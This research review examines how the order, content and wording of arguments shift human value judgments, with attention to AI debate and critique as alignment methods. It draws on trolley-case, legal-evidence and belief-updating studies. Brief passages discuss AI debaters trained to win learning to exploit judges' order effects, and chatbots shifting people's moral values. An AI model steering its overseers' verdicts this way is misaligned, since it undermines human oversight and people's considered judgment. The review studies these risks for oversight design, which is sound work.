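# Path dependence of human value judgments under AI-structured argument

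## What path dependence means when AI systems structure the argument

Human value judgments are path dependent when a person's conclusion depends on how the arguments reached them. A reader who sees the case for a principle before the case against it may approve the principle, but might have rejected it if the order had been reversed, even if nobody lied in either version. This has become a practical problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what humans want. Several alignment methods would ask a person to approve a statement of values, or of what is right in some case, after AI systems have argued over it. Whoever arranges the argument may therefore have some influence over what the person approves.

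### From a draft to a verdict

The thing people approve or reject is usually a text. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, developers write down a set of principles and train a language model to follow them. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can read, cite and argue with a written constitution, whereas other training methods leave values implicit in a mass of preference ratings. A candidate text of this kind, whether a whole constitution or a single principle, is a proposal, and the judge is the person who hears the arguments and decides whether to endorse it.

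AI systems can already produce the draft. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) started with people's written reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another and their general statements about how AI should behave. A language model rephrased these as principles, a clustering program grouped similar ones, the model summarised each group, and a scoring step kept the best. Bell and colleagues present the output only as a candidate. The people who supplied the reasons and statements never saw the resulting principles, so the scores are not evidence of their support, and the framework has no method for ratifying the text.

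A judge deciding whether to ratify a long or technical proposal may need help. One form of help is a critique, an AI system's account of the proposal's faults, which the judge reads before giving a verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which such critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems.

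*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Both systems see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning, and the hope is that lying will be harder than refuting a lie. Debate is still an active proposal, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and Hilton, 2025) made it central to an argument that an AI research agent would not sabotage its work.

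The Habermas Machine, a mediation system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024, is an existing system similar to this arrangement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes its cycle: participants write opinions, the AI drafts group statements, participants rank the drafts and criticise the top one, and the AI revises it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the revised statements won more approval and that the groups ended up less divided. Approval could have risen because the statements improved or because the process changed participants' views.

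Suppose an AI system drafts a charter for a government's AI adviser, with a clause saying that the interests of future people count as much as those of people alive today. Two other AI systems debate the clause, or one of them writes a critique. A member of a citizens' panel, acting as the judge, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. An endorsement is the judge's sincere approval of a proposal after this process, so approval given only to get home early does not count.

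### Why designers want reasoned verdicts

Reading her the clause and asking for a yes or no would be simpler, but Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* why designers want more than that. By human values they mean, roughly, whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with allowance for differences between groups. A first reaction has not been corrected by reflection. They therefore contrast a direct question (do you prefer A or B?) with one about the reasoning (do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?), and they expect that answers to the direct question may be less accurate.

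The paper gives several reasons for distrusting direct answers. People have biases, and their quick answers mostly reflect fast heuristic judgment. They may lack knowledge that the question requires, as with a medical malpractice case that requires knowledge of both medicine and law. Some problems are too big to think through in the time available. Some answers are also local, since the right way to repay trust in one community may be wrong in another. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short announcement of the paper, adds that people's judgments of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally".

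Irving and Askell's remedy is to define the aligned answer as the one a person would give without these limits, with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available, and unlimited time to think. They connect this idealised answer with reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' term for a state in which a person's principles and judgments about particular cases fit together after each has been adjusted in light of the other. But they write that it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgments come from a messy combination of brain processes in which reasoning plays a limited part.

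The doubt matters more than its place in the paper suggests. Irving and Askell also remark that any alignment scheme is both a method for training a system and a proposed definition of alignment. If debate supplies the definition, and two fair debates would lead the same judge to opposite verdicts on the charter, the definition gives two conflicting answers. They offer some reassurance, since a back-and-forth conversation can make sense even with a judge who relies on intuition and emotion, and a system that recognises an unresolved question can often delay or do nothing. But delay helps only if someone notices that the question is unresolved, and a judge who has heard one debate and feels sure of her verdict gives no sign that it is.

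Their practical conclusion was that researchers should study the judges. They suggested that debate works as an amplifier, making a strong judge less biased and a weak judge more biased. There might be a threshold between the two, they thought, and nobody knew which side of it most people fall on. They proposed to find out without waiting for better AI, by having two humans debate in front of a third. They wanted to learn how well people judge by default, whether training improves their judgment, whether skill in one field carries over to another, and which restrictions on debaters make judging easier. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) treats the use of AI to draw better reasoning out of a human rater as a problem of human-computer interaction.

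For experiments of this kind, Irving and Askell ask for tasks on which the experimenters know the truth and the judge does not, because otherwise no one can score the judge. The charter has no answer key, but researchers can still ask whether the judge's verdict would survive a different but equally fair argument. A verdict that survived could still be wrong, since a dogmatist's verdicts are stable too, but it would be hard to treat one that didn't survive as the judge's considered view.

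### Honest argument

A deceived judge will obviously reach different verdicts, so this section counts an argument as fair only if it is honest, meaning that it contains no falsehoods, serves no concealed aim and uses no known fallacy. A debater that tries to win can meet this standard because the judge knows each side's aim. A critic trained to get proposals rejected fails the standard if its operator presents it as neutral, because that conceals its aim.

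*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, the experimenters had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, using an early anchor, extra length, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. Taken together, the rewrites moved judgments towards the rewritten side. The debaters had instructions to stick to the facts of the story, and only one of the four treatments used fallacies. All four still fail the test of honesty, because the experimenters chose each style to exploit the judge's biases and did not tell the judge.

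A debater who is honest in this sense still has to choose which true things to say, when to say them and how to word them.

### Paths and verdicts

A consideration is any fact, principle, case or argument that bears on the verdict. A path is the whole sequence a judge goes through: which considerations, in what order, in what words, over what time. Write V(p, s) for the verdict of person p after path s. The verdict of p is path-dependent if there are two paths s and t, both honest and both reasonable, such that

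V(p, s) ≠ V(p, t).

In the definition, "reasonable" excludes paths that no fair-minded organiser would choose, such as an hour for one side and a minute for the other. The symbol p stands for the person in a particular starting state, before any of the arguments. A panel member who has finished path s cannot then take path t as the same p, so the definition compares what happened on s with what would have happened on t.

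Path dependence has three grades, based on how two paths differ. The paths may contain different true considerations (content), the same considerations in a different sequence (order), or the same considerations in the same sequence with the same facts worded differently (wording). Time is also part of the path, and a tired judge may hear a point differently, but the three grades compare paths of similar length and pace.

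**Content.** One debate about the charter is about buried nuclear waste. A leak in five hundred years would poison villagers just as a leak today would, and ignoring people because of when they are born seems no more justified than ignoring them because of where they are born. Another debate is about how people not yet born may vastly outnumber the living, so giving them equal weight could demand heavy sacrifices from people alive today, including the poorest. The panel member might well endorse the clause after the first debate and reject it after the second. She may have reasoned well both times, since she was considering different reasons.

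Debate produces differences of content by design. Irving and colleagues do not want the debaters to list every relevant argument. A strong debater follows a single line of argument, and one that switches lines loses. Irving and Askell hope that one well-played debate can stand in for all the debates that did not take place. Critiques raise the same difficulty. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) warns that a detailed AI critique may shape human judgment through the issues it selects and how it presents them.

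An order effect is a change in the verdict that comes only from the sequence of the same material. It could occur if both debates contained the waste case and the numbers objection, word for word, but in opposite orders. If the waste case comes first, the panel member may adopt the principle that birth dates do not matter, and then treat the numbers objection as a problem to manage. If the numbers objection comes first, she may adopt the principle that the living have a prior claim, and then treat the waste case as an exception because one must not poison anybody.

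A difference in order is harder to excuse than a difference in content. Someone who weighed all the considerations at the end should reach the same judgment whichever came first, unless the order itself carries information, as when she believes that debaters lead with their best point. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) shows, in a formal model of step-by-step decisions, that path dependence in a single person involves some failure of perfect rationality.

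List also distinguishes a weak form of path dependence from a strong one. In the weak form, two orders lead to different sets of accepted propositions. In the strong form, a person accepts a proposition after one order and its negation after another. The panel member shows the weak form if she endorses equal weight on one path and merely withholds approval on the other. She shows the strong form if on the other path she would sign a statement that future people do not count equally. A ballot that offers only "endorse" and "reject" cannot distinguish the two forms. They call for different responses, since an undecided judge might only need more time.

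The draft could also have stated the same rule as "the interests of people alive today count for no more, and no less, than the interests of future people." The original wording draws attention to what future people gain, while this one draws attention to the priority that living people lose. If the panel member endorses the original and rejects the rewrite, with everything else the same, she shows a framing effect, which is a change in verdict caused only by the wording.

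The order and wording grades may be more closely related than they look. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, propose that a description works by changing which propositions a person considers first. On their account, the rewrite might lead the panel member to think about her own children before fairness between generations, even though the text follows the same order in both versions. If so, an organiser who fixes the order of the arguments has not fully fixed the order of the judge's thoughts.

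### Manipulation, learning and noise

Path dependence, unlike manipulation, does not depend on the speaker's intent. The persuasive chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) pushed people in a set direction, and their moral judgments were still different fourteen days later. The systems in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) acted as thinking partners with no persuasive direction, yet people's reported value priorities still shifted for a short time. Neither result measures path dependence, which would require comparing two honest paths to a verdict on the same proposal, but the second shows that influence does not require intent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that interaction can change what people want, either on purpose or as a by-product, and treats preference change as natural in itself.

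A manipulator can, however, exploit path dependence. In List's model, whoever sets the order of the propositions can change the outcome while the person's attitude to each one stays fixed. A debater rewarded in training only for winning could learn to open with whatever point people tend to hold on to, without ever saying anything false. It is not obvious whether such a habit counts as a concealed aim.

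Path dependence means that two paths through an argument end in different judgments, so a change of opinion along a single path, such as when a judge learns a new fact, does not by itself show it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a judge must choose between holidays in Alaska and Bali. The judge prefers Bali, switches to Alaska when one debater says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and switches back when the other replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. Both changes are reasonable, because each responds to a fact that would matter wherever it came up in the argument.

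We can use the same idea to test for the content grade, by telling the panel member after each debate about the charter what she would have heard in the other one. If her two verdicts then agree, they had differed only because each debate left her short of information. If they still differ, the cause is something other than missing content, most likely the order in which she heard it. Similarly, a better argument should persuade her wherever it comes in the debate and in any fair wording. If an argument persuades her only when it comes first, its success is at least partly due to its position.

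The test assumes that she already has a settled view, which full information would reveal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferences that only need better information from changes in what a person values, which can happen through drift, choice or transformation. If the panel member had no view about future people until the debate made her form one, two fully informed versions of her could disagree, and no earlier fact about her would determine which was mistaken.

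Response noise is the variation in a person's answers when she is asked the same question again and nothing else has changed. Suppose the panel member would endorse the charter six times in ten after either of two paths. If she gives one verdict after each path, the two will differ 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though there is no path dependence. If she would endorse it nine times in ten after one path and twice in ten after the other, the path matters. A test of a noisy judge therefore has to compare the probabilities of endorsement after each path, because a single reversal is very weak evidence of path dependence.

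Noise scatters a panel's verdicts, but a path that every member shares can push them all the same way and so look like consensus. Beltoft and colleagues would mark a constitutional provision as settled when deliberation converges, and as contested when disagreement persists after informed deliberation and attaches to a constituency. Two similar panels that heard different honest debates about the charter could each converge, one accepting the clause and the other rejecting it. Each panel on its own would report its verdict as settled, and the disagreement between the panels would not attach to any constituency.

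## How the order of moral cases changes judgments and principles

Two similar panels can reach opposite verdicts on the same charter only if the path of the debate shifts many members in the same direction. Experiments with moral cases give some idea of how many people a change of order can shift. Participants judge short stories, usually about killing one person to save several, and the experimenters vary which story comes first. Debaters arguing about values also use cases, such as the leaking waste in the charter debate.

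### The switch and the footbridge

Much of this research uses two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path, which kills him but slows the boxcar. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing the man.

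Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, concluded that the order of dilemmas does not always affect people's answers, and that the effects are not always large. In one series, where all the problems were of a single kind, the pattern of answers changed with the order. In two other series, which used different dilemmas, order had no major effect. The later experiments mostly use pairs of closely similar cases, so they probably show order effects near their strongest.

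Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with non-academics. They used trolley cases, pairs that contrast doing harm with failing to prevent it, and pairs about moral luck, in which the same conduct, such as drunk driving, turns out harmless in one story and fatal in the other. All three groups showed order effects of similar size.

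In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, a blog post about the study, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that people who saw the footbridge version of the trolley cases first tended to rate the two actions the same, condemning the push and then the switch. Among people who saw the switch case first, only about half rated the two actions the same. Many approved of the switch but did not go on to approve of the push.

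Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) measured this asymmetry in a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 1,418 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy. Everyone judged the switch case. Half also judged the footbridge case, and the other half judged a trapdoor case, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Participants gave ratings from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. The switch case averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the average verdict moved from slightly good to slightly bad. The footbridge case moved much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, and the trapdoor case went from 4.8 to 4.3. The share of participants who rated the switch and footbridge cases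 the same was 24 per cent when the switch case came first and 45 per cent when it came second.

*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) had proposed a stricter rule, under which only judgments of normally acceptable actions shift, and only when a case with an unacceptable action comes immediately before. The 2015 figures roughly fit this rule, although the footbridge and trapdoor ratings moved a little when they should not have moved. If the rule held for debates about values, going first would help a debater arguing against a trade-off more than one defending it. The debater arguing against it could open with a similar but clearly unacceptable case, while the opponent could not make the unacceptable case seem acceptable by opening with a mild one.

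### From cases to principles

These ratings do not yet show an order effect in the strict sense, where only the sequence of the material differs. People who rate the switch case second have already read the footbridge case, while people who rate it first have not, so the two groups differ in what they have considered as well as in the order. A question asked after both cases avoids this problem because everyone has read the same material.

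Schwitzgebel and Cushman put such a question to participants at the end of their 2012 experiment. It concerned the traditional doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would explain why the two trolley cases differ. The man's death on the footbridge is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect of diverting the boxcar. Without mentioning trolleys, they asked whether using one person's death as a means to saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as saving several with one death as a side effect. Answering "worse" counted as endorsing the doctrine.

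Schwitzgebel reports that, of the philosophers who saw the switch case first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw the footbridge case first. Leaving aside sampling error and response noise, the 16-point gap means that at least 16 in every 100 philosophers would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order.

The gap grew when the experimenters ordered two pairs of cases, the trolley pair and a moral luck pair, to influence judgments in the same direction. Seventy per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both pairs were in the order that encourages people to see a difference between the cases, compared with 28 per cent when both were in the opposite order. Among respondents with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialisation or competence in ethics, who already knew the doctrine well, the figures were 62 and 29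 per cent.

Schwitzgebel thinks some philosophers judged the cases first, partly under the influence of their order, and then chose a principle that justified their judgments. Jeremy Pierce objected in a comment on the post that some philosophers consider moving from judgments about cases to an underlying principle the proper way to do ethics. It is also half of the process that leads to reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle reached this way could still be true. But if philosophers' endorsement of principles changes with influences they would disown, he argued, a steady commitment to principles does not drive most philosophers' judgments of these cases. Both may be right, because working from cases to principles can be a respectable method and still produce different principles from the same cases.

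The order of the cases did not affect non-philosophers' answers to the question about double effect in the same way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them saw no connection between the abstract question and the stories they had read much earlier. If so, order affected the philosophers' principles because they were skilled at linking cases to principles. Order might also affect the principles of a lay judge in an AI debate, since the debaters would make the link for her, but these experiments did not test that.

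In the 2012 study, the order of cases changed philosophers' endorsement of double effect and of a principle about moral luck, but not of a principle about acts and omissions. The effect did not reappear in the 2015 experiment, where 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing the switch case first and 62 per cent after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one expected. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 points in the expected one, which excludes the 16-point difference found in 2012. Non-philosophers also differed in the unexpected direction (51 against 58 per cent), and Schwitzgebel and Cushman have no explanation for this.

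Unlike the first experiment, the second had no moral luck or act-omission cases, placed questions about disasters between the trolley cases and the principle, and told half of the participants to reflect carefully. Only 66 philosophers who didn't know about earlier research of this kind took the version closest to the original, which is too few to confirm or rule out the 2012 result. No one repeated the arrangement of two pairs that had produced the 42-point gap. Still, there is strong evidence that earlier cases change judgments of later ones, but only weak evidence that the order of cases changes the principle people endorse at the end. The weaker evidence is more relevant to approving a charter, because approving one means endorsing principles.

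Which cases people see may matter more for their principles than the order in which they see them. The 2015 experiment included a question on whether it is better or worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way. Among philosophers who had seen the trapdoor case, 32 per cent said personal harm was morally better, against 22 per cent of those who had seen the footbridge case. Non-philosophers were more likely to endorse double effect after the footbridge case (60 per cent) than after the trapdoor case (50 per cent), even though in both cases the victim's death is a means of saving the five. The push in the footbridge case made the contrast with the switch case stronger, and people seem to have used double effect to explain a difference that came partly from the push.

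A single case can also weaken people's belief in a principle they already hold. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) gave participants a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the action that would do the most good overall. That judgment contradicts a utilitarian principle that many of the participants otherwise accepted. After judging the dilemma, they believed the principle less, and the change lasted several hours.

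An effect that lasts several hours can carry a changed belief from a morning debate to an afternoon vote, but it is weak evidence that the judge would still hold that belief a month later. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) describes the stability of moral judgments over time as a relatively neglected issue. The result also doesn't show path dependence by itself. To test for that, an experimenter would have to present the counterexample and the case for the principle in both orders.

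### Consistency or salience

Researchers have two main explanations for order effects across cases. One is that people want to be consistent. A person who has condemned the push notices that the switch also kills one to save five, and condemns it too, perhaps to avoid looking careless or biased. The other is salience, where the first case draws attention to something the person would want to consider in the second but would otherwise have overlooked. The cause affects how much weight the later verdict deserves, because under salience the person has learned something relevant from the first case, while under consistency she may be defending an answer she would not have given if the cases had come in the other order.

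The explanations also make different predictions. If people want to be consistent, their judgment of each case should move towards their judgment of the case before it. Salience could change judgments of one case and not the other, and could move them towards the earlier verdict or away from it. A simple consistency account therefore has trouble explaining why order has little effect on judgments of the footbridge case, though its defenders can add that some actions are so plainly wrong that people won't adjust their answers.

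*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) tested both explanations in five studies with 1,023 people, nearly all of them laypeople. In the first study, 199 participants played the judge in a civil case. A hospital patient who wanted to die asked the court to let him end his life at the hospital so that his organs could save two other people. He had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. In the multiple sclerosis case, 62 per cent of participants granted the application when they saw that case first, but only 39 per cent did when it followed the depression case, which most people refused.

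The second study, with about 200 participants, used a murder trial modelled on an English case of 1884, in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. In the captain version, three starving sailors agree to draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. In the apprentice version, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill the apprentice and do so while he sleeps. The table gives average ratings, from 0 to 100, of how acceptable the application was in the first study and how reasonable the sailors' defence was in the second.

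| Case | Rating in first place | Rating in second place |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 57.9 | 43.4 |
| Depression | 32.8 | 27.2 |
| Captain | 69.3 | 64.4 |
| Apprentice | 51.5 | 36.2 |

Only the multiple sclerosis and apprentice ratings changed by more than chance could easily explain. Ratings of the multiple sclerosis case moved towards the verdict on the depression case, as a wish to be consistent would predict. But participants became harsher towards the men who killed the apprentice after judging the more acceptable captain case. This contradicts both the consistency account and the rule that judgments shift only for acceptable actions, and only after unacceptable ones. The third study found the same effect: 71 per cent of participants who saw the apprentice case alone gave a guilty verdict, against 92 per cent of those who had judged the captain case first.

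The third study counts against salience, which had looked like the better explanation. If the captain case worked by making people realise that the sailors could have chosen their victim fairly, by drawing lots, then simply telling participants about the lottery should have had a similar effect. A further group read a neutral statement from the prosecutor that drawing lots would have been fairer, but it had almost no effect, with 75 per cent of them voting guilty compared with 71 per cent of those who had heard nothing about drawing lots.

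The fifth study made the same point more vividly with the true story of the whaling ship *Essex*, which sank in 1820 and whose survivors drew lots after about two months at sea. Of the participants who read the story, 68 per cent gave a guilty verdict, compared with 63 per cent of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some readers had taken in the information, since 37 per cent later mentioned a fairer way of choosing, compared with 9 per cent of the others. But most readers did not mention one, so the study was a weaker test than it appears.

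In the fourth study, 85 students discussed the apprentice case in groups of about six, on the theory that discussion would reveal the missing point, while 29 others judged it alone. In both conditions 72 per cent of individuals voted guilty. But some groups agreed on guilty and others on not guilty, and when members later gave their own verdicts, only 11 of the 85 departed from their group's. Small groups will differ by chance, and some members may have wanted to look consistent. Even so, each student's final verdict depended heavily on which group they happened to join.

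*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* raises the possibility that deciding a case affects people more than hearing about it. The participants who became harsher had just given a verdict on the captain, while those who only read about a lottery had not committed themselves to anything. If so, order would matter more in a debate where the judge gives an interim verdict on each example than in one where she only listens until the end. The suggestion is speculative, and no group in the five studies read the captain case without judging it.

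All four ratings in the table were lower in second place, so people may simply judge the second of two cases more severely, whatever the first is about. None of the studies checked for this by having a group judge an unrelated case first. The trolley results count against a general tendency of this kind, since the footbridge and trapdoor actions were judged slightly less bad in second place. Such a tendency alone also would not explain why ratings fell much further for two of the legal cases than for the other two. But without the comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the change in the legal cases came from the content of the earlier case.

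Order effects can also spread beyond a single person. Courts follow precedent, so a verdict that depended on which case came first can bind judges who would have decided otherwise. Mike Otsuka suspects a similar effect in moral philosophy. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, he quoted his own conjecture that philosophers accept certain variants of the trolley problem because they first met them alongside the switch case. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published trolley papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

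### Expertise and careful thought

Many philosophers doubted that results from untrained survey participants applied to experts. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, describes this "expertise defense", which puts the burden on experimenters to show that trained philosophers are just as unreliable. The designers of an AI debate could similarly argue that trained judges with time to think would not be so easily swayed. There was some reason to expect experts to do better, because earlier researchers had found that philosophers do unusually well on short maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students evaluate arguments better than several comparison groups.

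Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 experiment to give philosophers a fair chance to avoid order effects. They used famous cases, so that a philosopher who saw one trolley problem could guess what was coming next. They also asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These instructions had some effect. The median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds in the reflective group and 49 seconds in the other group, and 39 per cent of the reflective group rated the two trolley cases the same, against 54 per cent of the others. But reflection did not detectably shrink the order effect. Philosophers showed about the same order effects as other academics, and a separate test found that wording also affected the two groups about equally.

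The sample was large enough to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting even a small difference between philosophers and other academics in how far order moved their ratings. One analysis suggested slightly weaker order effects among philosophers, but the result was not statistically significant. Comparisons among the philosophers are less certain. Only a fifth of them claimed expertise on the trolley problem and double effect, and 40 per cent said that they had held a stable opinion on these issues beforehand. Neither group's ratings were detectably steadier than those of the other philosophers. The ratings of professors specialising in ethics looked less steady, if anything. Among these professors, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same when the switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 per cent of the other philosophers. That comparison included only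 99 ethicists and was one of many of its kind in the study, so the difference may well be due to chance.

The experiment does not show what longer or better-organised reflection could do. Its participants thought alone, for a minute or two, about cases shown one at a time. Nobody challenged their first answers or warned them that order affects such judgments. Aaron Maltais suggested such a warning in another comment on the 2012 post. Schwitzgebel thought it might well reduce the effect but could also backfire by making people more anxious to be consistent.

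The result surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman. They are still inclined to think that order would have little effect on people with enough expertise, and they would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, one of the philosophers who made the trolley problem famous, to change her verdict with the order of the cases. But they have not yet found evidence of a level of expertise that eliminates the effect.

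## How the order of arguments in a debate moves the verdict

A judge in a debate hears arguments for and against one proposal, whereas the participants in the trolley experiments judged separate cases one after another. Psychologists call it primacy when earlier arguments influence the verdict more, and recency when later ones do. A debater who only wants to win should speak first if judges show primacy and last if they show recency.

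Experiments on legal evidence have found both primacy and recency effects, as reviewed in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025). In a 2002 experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen, mock jurors put the probability of guilt at 0.72 when a strong prosecution came before a weak defence and at 0.75 when the defence came first, a small recency effect. Costabile and Klein found that incriminating evidence led to more convictions when it came late in a trial, apparently in part because jurors remembered it better. Other researchers have argued for primacy, and one group found that people who began with the hypothesis that a suspect was guilty rated incriminating evidence as more reliable than exonerating evidence. Family doctors making a diagnosis showed recency in one study, but a later study that presented the information in other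 formats found no order effect.

### A formula for changing one's mind

In 1992 the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model, which tries to explain when each effect occurs. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, restate its equations. Let S be the strength of the judge's belief that a proposal deserves endorsement, from 0 to 1, and let s be the strength of an argument, also from 0 to 1. If the judge updates her belief after every argument, which Hogarth and Einhorn call step-by-step processing, then

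after an opposing argument, new S = S − a·S·s

after a supporting argument, new S = S + b·(1 − S)·s.

The numbers a and b, also between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive she is to opposition and to support. An opposing argument removes a share of her belief, and a supporting argument removes a share of her doubt. The same objection therefore lowers her belief in a proposal more when she is confident in it than when she is sceptical. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

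Suppose the panel member judging the charter is undecided about the clause on future people (S = 0.5) and fully sensitive to both sides (a = b = 1). She hears one argument for the clause and one against it, each of strength 0.6.

| Order | Start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, then opposition | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Opposition, then support | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

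If she endorses whenever her belief is above 0.5, she rejects the clause in one order and endorses it in the other. The gap of 0.36 between her final beliefs is the product of the two arguments' strengths, 0.6 × 0.6. In general, for a supporting argument of strength s and an opposing one of strength t, the gap is a·b·s·t. It doesn't depend on her starting belief, so it is as large for a nearly convinced judge as for an undecided one. But two supporting arguments lead to the same belief in either order, because each removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt.

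The model therefore predicts strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, a 1993 test of the model, found recency with inconsistent evidence, and the effect was stronger when the pieces of evidence differed more in value. It persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that order changed experienced tax professionals' beliefs about ambiguous tax treatments. Inexperienced ones were unaffected by order but swayed by what the client wanted. Experience seems to have protected the first group from the client's influence. In *Time for an update*, Schreiner et al. (2024) showed people a series of invented study results and found that they gave the latest result more weight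 than the earlier ones.

The order effect does not average out over more rounds. If each side makes three arguments of strength 0.6, the panel member ends at 0.29 when the supporter opens and at 0.71 when the opponent does. Real debaters would run out of equally strong points, and full sensitivity is an extreme assumption. With lower sensitivity (a = b = 0.5), the original two arguments leave her at 0.455 or 0.545, depending on their order. The verdicts are still opposite, but ordinary response noise could hide a difference in belief this small.

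The model can also produce primacy, mainly when the judge forms a view only at the end. In one version of this end-of-sequence process, she starts from the opening argument and makes a single adjustment for everything that followed. If she adjusts too little, the opening argument has the most influence. Step-by-step processing can also produce primacy if her attention declines during the debate. In the example, the opening speaker wins if this decline reduces the closing argument's effective strength from 0.6 to below 0.375.

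It is hard to say which process describes an AI debate. A judge who gives one verdict at the end may follow the end-of-sequence process, which would make her prone to primacy, or she may update silently after each speech. White and colleagues also note that Hogarth and Einhorn associated complex tasks with recency. The model explains how order could matter in a debate over values, but it does not firmly predict whether earlier or later arguments would have more influence.

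### Legal professionals and the order of evidence

Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of six real criminal cases to 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants rated the suspect's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

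The half that came second had more influence. Final ratings of guilt were higher when the incriminating half came second, by an average of 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors, 0.08 for attorneys and 0.21 for laypeople. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that legal training makes no difference to the effect, because the study had so few prosecutors and attorneys that it could easily have missed a real difference. The study is much better evidence that training does not remove the effect.

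The gap was largest in the case of a man who confessed to possessing amphetamine, although a laboratory test showed that his powder was salt and caffeine. It was smallest in a case where both halves of the evidence indicated that the crime had taken place and disagreed only about whether the suspect had an accomplice. This fits the model, in which strongly opposed arguments produce larger order effects, although two cases cannot confirm it. The order effect in the amphetamine case is also hard to justify as reasonable, because the laboratory result undermines the confession whichever one a person reads first.

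Participants read printed booklets wherever they liked over about two weeks, so nobody could check that they read the halves in the intended order. A follow-up with 52 psychology students in a supervised classroom found the same recency effect, which makes careless reading an unlikely explanation. The study is also limited because the first author recruited the legal professionals through his own network, and because a short summary split into two opposing halves is much simpler than a trial. That simplification matters less for AI debate than for the courts, since a short debate with one speech on each side resembles the summaries more than a trial does.

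### Asking for a verdict halfway through

For three of the six cases, participants also rated the suspect's guilt after reading the first half. This interim rating pushed the final one further in the direction of the second half. When the incriminating half came first, people who gave an interim rating ended up more convinced of the suspect's innocence than people who read the same two halves but rated guilt only at the end. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the Evaluation Bias. The order effect was also larger in the cases with an interim rating, so the gaps reported above, which combine both kinds of case, probably overstate the effect on people who judge only once.

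The bias also occurs outside law. White and colleagues had earlier found it in four experiments using an opinion survey, with 868 people from 84 organisations. People rated an item more extremely if they had just rated a contrasting item than if they had only read the contrasting item.

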